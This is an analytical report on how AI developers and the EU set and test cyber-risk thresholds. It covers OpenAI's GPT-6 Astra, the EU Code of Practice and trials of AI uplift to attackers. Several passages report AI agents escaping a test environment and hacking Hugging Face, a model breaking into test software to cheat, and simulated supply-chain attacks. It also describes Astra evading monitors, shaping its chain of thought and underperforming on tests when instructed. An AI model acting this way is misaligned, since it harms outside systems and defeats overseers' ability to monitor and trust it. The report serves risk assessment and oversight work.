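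OpenAI reported that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create an exploit proving a flaw is real with standard access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but an attacker with a stolen or fraudulent account could use them too. With Daybreak Blue, Astra still completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, so some restrictions remained.

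### Harm without a human attacker

OpenAI's safety case for Astra covers severe harm from both misuse by a malicious person and harmful actions the model takes without anyone's authorisation. The AI Security Institute's template was based on a human attacker, as were most cyber thresholds. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards against misaligned models inside the company, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how uncertain that requirement was. OpenAI applied this requirement to both internal and public use of Astra.

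OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack the company. They had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentions similar accidents involving Anthropic and Meta, including one in which a Meta model hacked an outside system after a testing company's configuration error.

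Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for testing when the incident occurred. The company believes the safeguards would have prevented it. That is only partly reassuring, because developers have to switch off such safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, so testing whether a model has reached a cyber threshold creates some of the risk that the threshold is meant to control.

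Uplift can't measure the risk of a model acting without authorisation, because there is no attacker for the model to help. That risk depends on how often the model takes unauthorised actions, whether the systems around it can contain them, and how much damage it can do if they can't. Capability tests help assess containment and damage. On Sandbox Bench, Astra exploited 10 of 22 targets similar to software in OpenAI's internal systems. That software has further layers of protection around it, but the result makes it hard to argue that Astra couldn't escape. OpenAI instead relies mainly on evidence that Astra behaves well, with monitoring as a second safeguard.

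To test whether Astra would cheat, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test software. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to break into that software in 55% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI had not trained Astra on traps like these, so this is evidence that its broader training against cheating generalized.

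OpenAI's result of zero did not hold in every test. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra created fake identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects, without affecting any real systems. The contrast suggests that a model's tendency to act without authority depends heavily on the situation, so a few tests can't establish that the rate is low in general. Astra also showed signs of recognising that it was in a test more often than Sol did, in about 9% of simulated coding tasks compared with 3%. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the real rate of unauthorised action could be higher than the measured one.

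In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, Sol received serious misconduct flags on about 0.13% of tasks and Astra on roughly half as many, about 0.06%. At that rate, a million tasks would still produce about 600 flags. Most misconduct in coding work comes from a model being too eager to finish or assuming too much permission. This is far from a major cyberattack, but similar habits are more dangerous in a model that can develop zero-day exploits.

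Monitoring is supposed to catch what training misses. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. A model could steal or delete data within that hour, although Astra needed 12 hours for its operating-system exploit. Monitoring of public use can pause some tasks automatically, but not those sent through certain developer interfaces.

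Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at release, reported that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check for signs of misconduct. In medium-length samples, Astra followed testers' instructions about how this reasoning should look 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol. When told to sabotage a task secretly, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors, but a monitor with access to all its actions, tuned to miss as little as possible, caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

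Astra could also underperform on tests without detection when testers told it to, which would weaken any future inability argument for a similar model.

The Critical threshold was probably set too high to guard against unauthorised action by models. In the Hugging Face incident, models that OpenAI had not rated Critical had already broken into another company. Astra, the first model to receive that rating, was not involved. OpenAI has since applied some protections below the threshold, including required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It also plans to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to cover safeguards throughout training.

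## Cyber offence in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic follow cyber policies that they wrote and can change. In the European Union, they are also bound by the AI Act, which requires companies that supply the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 describes one way to do so. The Code sets out in detail how a developer should reach a decision about cyber risk, but it lets the developer choose its own threshold.

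### Who has to comply

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They warned in an accompanying statement, included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

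*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether they sign or not. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, while Meta has to find another way. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A signatory that departs from the Code loses its simplest proof of compliance, but any fine would be for breaking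 the Act.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on time, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

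### What counts as cyber offence

Signatories must assess four "specified" systemic risks for every model the chapter covers: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory that considers its model harmless must therefore still assess its cyber risk.

The Code defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to begin carrying out attacks, or significantly increasing the potential impact of attacks. The Code's examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling.

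This definition covers help for novices, faster work by experts and larger operations. Unlike California's SB 53, it sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, and it does not exclude human-directed attacks. But the Code does not define "large-scale", "sophisticated" or "significantly". A model that helped criminals repeat the Change Healthcare attack at many companies could do large-scale harm without much sophistication, since those attackers logged in with stolen credentials. The definition's reference to lower barriers to entry suggests that such a model would count, but a developer could dispute that.

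Hacking that nobody requested, as in the Hugging Face incident, fits better under loss of control than under cyber offence. Loss of control is the risk that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories have to assess both risks.

### From scenarios to a report

The developer begins by writing scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to develop exploits for hospital software. It also gathers information that does not depend on the model, for example from incident databases and forecasts.

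Next, the developer evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected abilities. Elicitation must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could achieve, so a scenario with a state attacker requires more effort than one with an amateur. Evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Irregular was short of time when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the model qualifies for a lighter procedure or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

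The developer then models how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. These estimates can be expressed in words, such as "moderate", so developers that distrust numerical estimates of cyber risk do not have to produce them.

To judge the result, the developer needs "systemic risk tiers", which work like capability thresholds. For each of the four specified risks, the tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one the model has not reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

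The developer must leave a safety margin when it applies the tiers. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that attackers might bypass. The Code sets no formula or minimum size for the margin, so a developer could use a calculation like the earlier one for Google's alert threshold, or a much less cautious one.

The developer can proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, the developer must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

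A company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must justify the decision to release, describe the safety margin and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends the main justification without delay. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed.

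After release, the developer has to monitor the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The time limit for reporting starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the AI Office might not hear about a well-hidden attack for months.

| Result of the incident | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
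| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

### A model below its developer's threshold

Suppose a developer tests models on 20 simulated attacks against company networks. It sets its cyber tier at 10 completed attacks and considers the risk below that level acceptable without special safeguards. Its new model completes six, which appears to put it well below the tier.

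The developer's main scenario involves a criminal group that can build its own agent software, so the developer has to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as that group could. With better software, the model completes eight attacks. The developer expects improved tools to add three more before its next report in six months. This safety margin brings the total to 11, so the developer can no longer rely on the model's inability. Without the extra elicitation, the total with the same margin would have been nine, and the inability argument would have appeared to hold.

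The developer could now limit access or add monitoring, test whether those measures withstand attackers, and reassess the risk. Its case would then become a safeguard argument. It could also argue that the margin is too large or that the tier should be 12. The Code does not rule out either number, but the developer would have to justify its choice to the AI Office.

Even with a total of nine, the developer would still need outside testing, a Model Report, monitoring after release and incident reporting. It would also have to protect the model's weights unless anyone could already download a more capable model. It would have to explain why completing whole attacks is the right measure, since that test, as with Gemini 3 Pro, does not measure uplift. The Code requires test results to be a valid guide to behaviour outside the test, so the AI Office could challenge the choice of measure on that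 basis.

### The lighter route for similar models

A developer can avoid some of this work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of both general and cyber ability, apart from negligible measurement error or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no other known differences that would materially raise the risk.

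A model that qualifies for cyber offence does not need outside testing for that risk, before release or during later monitoring. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, it does not need the six-monthly updates either. The developer must still do its own assessment and explain the comparison in its Model Report.

A developer can use this route for an inability argument if the earlier model was safe because it lacked the relevant capabilities. The Code allows models released before its publication to serve as references without a full assessment, provided there is no other reason to consider their risks unacceptable. The chairs named OpenAI's o3 as one of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. If OpenAI built a small, cheap model in late 2026 that was no more capable than o3, it could rely on the inability argument it made for its models in 2025. If the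 earlier model was safe because of its safeguards, the new model also needs comparable protection.

The route is little use for a new frontier model, which will normally score higher than its predecessors. Quick benchmarks could also miss an important improvement. Among OpenAI's tests, for example, only the Cyber Range showed a clear gain from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex. The condition about other known differences should stop a developer from ignoring such a gain, but only if it has run the harder test.

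### Who sets the level

The Code does not define acceptable cyber risk. Each developer sets its own tiers and explains why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable. Signatories' published cyber thresholds differ greatly, and some would need additions to meet the Code's requirements.

| Signatory | Published cyber standard | Difficulty under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical, both based on capability | GPT-6 Astra has reached Critical, so the Code requires a further tier above it |
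| Google | One Critical Capability Level, based on uplift and added harm at "severe scale" | Google gives no figure for "severe scale", which makes the level hard to measure |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy | The Code requires at least one measurable cyber tier |
| xAI | A catastrophic event means more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | This describes harm, while the Code requires tiers based on capability |

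The companies may have filled these gaps in the frameworks they give the AI Office. The Code requires them to submit those frameworks unredacted, but to publish only a summary, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore be able to compare cyber tiers that the public cannot see.

The main argument for this flexibility is that models improve quickly. If the Code had set a limit based on Cybench in July 2025, Claude Mythos Preview would have made it useless within a year. The chairs suggested reviewing the Code about every two years. The length of cyber task that models can complete would grow about 34-fold between reviews at the AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months. A requirement for "state-of-the-art" testing becomes stricter as methods improve, without amendment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers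 the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice.

The argument against it is that a company eager to release a model can set a high tier, choose a small margin and write a plausible justification for both. The AI Office can question that reasoning but has no official figure to compare it with. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter on a related concern from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to develop the capacity to check claims such as those about test results.

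Rapid progress is a good reason to let developers choose their tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much harm is acceptable. A benchmark can become obsolete in months, while the amount of damage a society will tolerate changes much more slowly. The Commission could set that amount and leave the choice of tests to developers. Developers would still need to estimate how much damage a given test score implies, which existing risk models cannot do reliably, but they would all be aiming for the same level of safety.

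### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

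In October, the Commission disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. In November, Uuk reported further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made in response.

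By 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act exempts research, since the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such failures. The Code commits signatories to assessing risk throughout a model's life, including before release. That supports the Commission's position, but a voluntary code can't remove an exemption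 from the Act.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require reports of similar incidents in future. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, nonetheless complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

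These cases concern accidents, so they may not settle how high a cyber tier can be. The European Commission's 2026 publications help little with that question. *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July, promised more capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market, but it creates no new obligations, as Revera's *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan* points out. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October, interpreted the Code's rules on who within a company is responsible for managing risk.

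The new evaluation capacity will cover cybersecurity and should begin operating in 2027, according to ICTbusiness' *EC Presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI*. Until then, the AI Office has limited means of checking developers' claims independently. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit.

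## What cyber thresholds measure and why they are hard to write

The EU Code of Practice leaves each developer to set its own cyber threshold, and developers have chosen to guard against different dangers. Some thresholds focus on novice attackers, some on expert attackers and others on the scale of attacks. Developers often test for something other than the danger their threshold describes.

### What developers agree on

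The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) gives the fullest account of what developers' cyber thresholds have in common. The Forum is an industry body, and the report sets out the thresholds of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It identifies two capabilities that call for more safeguards, which are significantly helping people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and completing whole attacks without human help. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step up.

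Members of the Frontier Model Forum agree that no single test can determine whether a model has reached a threshold. The Forum suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than existing tools at planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining privileges inside a network, and attacking a hardened target on its own.

The agreement about novices is weaker than this summary suggests. Only two of the six companies mention less-skilled attackers in their thresholds. Amazon refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and Microsoft refers to people of low or medium skill. The other four don't specify an attacker. The Forum also lists Anthropic's description of dangerous cyber operations as a threshold, but Anthropic's policy commits the company only to investigating that ability.

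Meta's thresholds are a useful check on the others because they describe outcomes instead of skills. Cyber 1 is the automated end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practices, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

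Cyber 1 gives examples of what a protected network has, while OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened" gives none. But such a standard leaves out attacks on networks without those protections. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare got in through remote access that lacked a second login step, so a model that could repeat those attacks everywhere might still not reach Cyber 1.

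| Threshold | Attacker | Kind of help | Target | Main evidence | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute template (example) | Technical non-expert | Performing at a higher tier of skill | Critical infrastructure | CTF scores against human baselines | Novices |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | Finding new flaws and automating their exploitation | Not stated | Question sets, CTFs | People with some training |
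| Microsoft High | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Includes critical infrastructure | Question set | Novices |
| Microsoft Critical | Low skill, or expert with ample resources | Exploiting major flaws, or novel strategies | Hardened, for the expert | Question set | Novices and experts |
| Google | Not stated | Uplift that adds severe expected harm | Not stated | Automated challenges, expert review | Mainly experts |
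| Anthropic (no formal threshold) | Not stated | Enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not stated | CTFs, known flaws, real software | Experts and scale |
| OpenAI High | Not stated | Automating operations or exploitation | Reasonably hardened | CTFs, known flaws, simulated networks | Scale |
| OpenAI Critical | Anyone who can set a goal | Zero-days or novel attacks without human help | Hardened; many critical systems for zero-days | Real software, simulated networks | Scale and new kinds of attack |
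| Meta Cyber 1 and 2 | Not stated | Automated attacks and zero-days | Best-practice networks and software | CTFs and other benchmarks | Scale |
| Meta Cyber 3 | Not stated | Fraud and scams | Individuals and companies | CTFs and other benchmarks | Scale |
| EU Code | Any malicious actor | Lower barriers or greater impact | Includes critical infrastructure | Each developer's own measurable tiers | All three |

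Where a definition names no attacker, the last column is an inference from the rest of the row. For Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the evidence column covers only the public benchmarks the Forum lists, and the companies may run other tests.

Tests are furthest from what they are meant to measure when a threshold concerns help to novices. Microsoft wants to know whether a model helps unskilled people do serious damage, but SecBench, the benchmark listed for this purpose, consists of questions put to the model. A model could answer every question and still not help someone who doesn't know what to ask. The AI Security Institute's template has the same problem if a developer runs only automated tests.

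Google's threshold concerns what attackers gain from using Gemini, while its tests measure what Gemini can do alone. OpenAI's High threshold concerns attacks on defended targets, but OpenAI tested its models on simulated networks without defenders. The Forum lists Cybench for Meta, but Cybench has little to do with Meta's fraud threshold. Three companies also cite SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair software.

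### Trials with novices

The most direct test of whether AI helps novices carry out cyberattacks is a randomised trial that the AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people three attack chains to attempt (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Only half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

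Almost nobody completed the harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Most estimates were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish. Those who finished were 2.2 times faster with AI, but comparing only finishers undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

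A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices would have had AI and 39 would not. With completion rates near 50%, chance alone could shift the difference between the groups by about 22 points in either direction. The trial therefore neither confirms nor rules out an 18-point gain.

Refusals may also have reduced the effect. Half of the participants with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. An inability argument concerns a model without safeguards, so a trial with ordinary public models probably underestimates the relevant uplift.

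Newer models had already surpassed these results when RAND published them in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install the tool could now do the same. That is likely, but no novices took part, and in at least one case a model saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target.

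A smaller experiment found a clear benefit for novices in reverse engineering. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse two programs, one with help from models such as GPT-4o and one without. They scored each person's written explanation and divided the score by the time taken. AI raised the novices' rate by about 98%, to the level of the experts, who gained little. The size of the novices' gain is uncertain because the paper gives their unaided rate as 0.04 points a minute in one place and 0.06 in another, compared with 0.07 with AI.

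A hacking contest produced the opposite pattern, with experienced teams gaining most from AI agents and less-skilled ones doing worse, according to *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026). Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without attempted 36 challenges over 72 hours, and that the teams with AI completed more. But teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Running an agent well was also a separate skill, which beginners might lack.

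### Trials with skilled attackers

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a trial with skilled attackers. The researchers recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by experience of penetration testing, the authorised hacking that companies use to find their own weaknesses. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network, and the researchers also had the same AI attack it alone.

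| Result | People without AI (20) | People with AI (20) | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of security findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 | 13 | No |
| Total actions outside the permitted targets | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The AI alone found more weaknesses than the average person but never got past the outer part of the network. A developer that tested only the agent could have concluded that it was unable to complete an attack, yet its help raised the share of people who got inside from 15% to 65%. Google's and OpenAI's automated tests could miss this kind of help. The comparison is limited because it relies on a single run of the agent, and an agent that gets inside in one run out of three would still fail a single run two times out of three.

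Human judgement seems to have mattered most after the first break-in. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,131 human interventions, and the largest share, 31%, came while participants were trying to move deeper into the network. In almost half of all interventions, people told the agent what to do next.

The trial provides less evidence about the best hackers. The highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI, and the highest score with AI was 135. No published controlled trial appears to have tested teams like those of an intelligence service, which might benefit from AI in different ways.

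### Evidence on scale

There also appears to be no published controlled trial of how many more attacks a group can run with AI. The nearest evidence comes from costs and records of misuse.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that a full-length attempt at its cyber range "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. With $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. Neither open-weight model completed the range, so these figures show how cheap attempts have become but not what a success costs.

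More agents can also find more flaws. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used two teams of agents to search 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21, while a team that shared information found 266, apparently using about four times as many tokens. But finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack.

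Anthropic has also rated people who used its models for cyber operations by how much the AI helped them. The share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of a year to 56% in the second. This is evidence about real attackers, but it includes no comparison group of attackers working without AI.

### Why thresholds are hard to specify

Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 95% of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI for that work in the previous year. A threshold that leads a developer to restrict a model's hacking skills will therefore also slow some defenders, and the net effect depends on which side makes better use of the model. Legitimate use also carries risks. In the trial, 15 of the 20 people with AI strayed outside the permitted targets, compared with two of the 20 without it.

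The important terms in cyber thresholds have no agreed test. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" uplift, and that there is little consensus on what "best practice" security includes. The effect was visible with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical while Irregular found it unable to defeat "fully hardened" targets.

Benchmarks quickly become too easy. Almost no one using the chatbots of August 2025 could solve RAND's harder challenges, but agents using models available by April 2026 solved them all. A model may also have seen the solutions to public challenges in training. Developers can write new tests, but then they can't compare the scores directly with a limit they set on the old ones. The Frontier Model Forum adds that comparisons between companies are difficult too, because developers give their models different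 tools.

Simulated networks usually have no people defending them. Sperisen and colleagues argue that relevant tests now need active defenders, but these tests cost more to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill. The same model might evade a small firm's only IT worker but fail against a bank's security team. A threshold based on such a test would have to specify the defenders as carefully as the network.

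Harm also depends on how fast defenders install fixes. If the number of vulnerable systems halves every *h* days once a fix is available, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*).

| Time attackers need to build an exploit | Still vulnerable if the share halves every 30 days | Still vulnerable if it halves every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 25% | 0.02% |
| 10 days | 79% | 25% |
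| 1 day | 98% | 87% |

A model that cuts the time attackers need to exploit a vulnerability from 60 days to 10 is far more dangerous when patching is slow. But if attackers need only a day, even fast patching leaves most systems exposed. Meta's Cyber 2 is the only threshold in the comparison that mentions the race between attackers and defenders.

Patching may also slow down while attacks speed up. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that some called "Black October", and cites reporting that incident responders were under strain. The article is commentary and does not measure patching times, and disclosures can reflect defenders' success in finding flaws. Still, it shows why a developer cannot assume that defences will stay as they were when it wrote its threshold.

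### The moving baseline

Uplift is measured against what attackers can do without a developer's newest system, and models that anyone can download keep raising that baseline. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", one of the institute's cyber ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute considers the estimate from ranges less reliable because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

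Later estimates are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates the lag at six to seven months using Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model released in November matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

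GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity. At least on short tasks, its safeguards delayed access to that level of skill by only about four months for people willing to run their own model. That delay still has value if defenders use it to fix their systems.

The lag also affects what a threshold means. Amazon counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Once an open model catches up, a new Amazon model of equal ability provides no uplift by that standard and falls below the threshold, even though attackers are better equipped than before. This is partly reasonable, because withholding the model would prevent little harm. But if every developer used such a baseline, each release could raise it and make the next release easier to justify. Google avoids this problem by using a world without generative AI as its baseline.

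### Whether benchmarks misstate the risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in 2025 that tests of what a model can do misstate the risk, because harm also depends on whether attackers adopt the model and how much damage it helps them do. The RAND trial supports this argument. GPT-5 could solve many hacking challenges by itself, but people with chatbots of that generation gained little measurable benefit. In the penetration-testing trial, too, the agent's high score did not reflect its failure to reach the internal network.

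Other evidence suggests that benchmarks can understate the risk. The consultancy Booz Allen found that only one of the 18 models it tested could carry out a whole attack, but it argues that software connecting a model to tools and memory can greatly increase what the model achieves. Booz Allen has an interest in promoting such software, since it urges the US to master AI for offensive operations. RAND's retest offers more independent support, although the newer models account for some of the improvement. Johnson reports that cheaper models can now match stronger ones on some tasks because users can afford to run them many more times. A test with a fixed number of attempts would miss this effect.

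Designing a benchmark around novices doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues break eight simple attacks into harmless-looking steps and test whether models will help with each. The test measures a model's willingness to assist, but a real novice would have to know how to divide up the attack.

Events in 2026 support the critique's warning about what scores mean, but they don't justify discounting high scores. Models that did well on benchmarks also broke into real companies' systems during tests that went wrong, and the attackers Anthropic observed were getting more help from AI. Scores correctly indicated the direction of change, though they were a poor measure of how much harm would follow and for whom. Low scores deserve more suspicion than high ones, because a model that fails to carry out an attack alone may still help a person complete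 it.

### Thresholds on misuse, cost or operations

One remedy is to base thresholds on observed misuse. A developer might have to add safeguards when more than 50% of the attackers it detects are medium- or high-risk. This rule would cover forms of help that testers had not imagined. But the share can change for reasons unrelated to danger. If a developer detected 33 medium- or high-risk attackers and 67 others in one period, then 33 and 26 in the next, the share would rise from 33% to 56% even though the number of medium- or high-risk attackers stayed the same. Anthropic reports that the number of attackers was growing, so this is unlikely to explain its figures.

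Observed misuse also comes too late to guide a first release, so it is more useful for correcting a threshold than for setting one. Developers can't see what people do with downloaded models. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to malicious activity, which would help developers check whether their test scores had predicted actual misuse.

A threshold on cost per success would address cheap models that succeed through repeated attempts. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at $85 an attempt costs $142 per success, while one that succeeds 5% of the time at $1.19 an attempt costs about $24. The less reliable model would be cheaper for an attacker who can fail unnoticed. Prices also fall after release, so a model could cross the threshold months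 after its developer had judged it safe.

Operational thresholds, such as Meta's Cyber 1, specify an attack that a model must not make possible. They are closer to real harm than a CTF score and easier to check than "severe scale", provided the developer describes the network and its defences in advance. Meta's version covers only automated attacks, so it would miss a model like the one in the penetration-testing trial. A better version would set a limit on how many skilled people could complete the operation with the model, compared with a similar group without it, while a security team tried to stop them.

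This is the most promising of the three for release decisions because it can directly measure help for novices or experts by changing who takes part. It can't easily measure scale, because a developer would also need to know how many operations one person could supervise and what each would cost.

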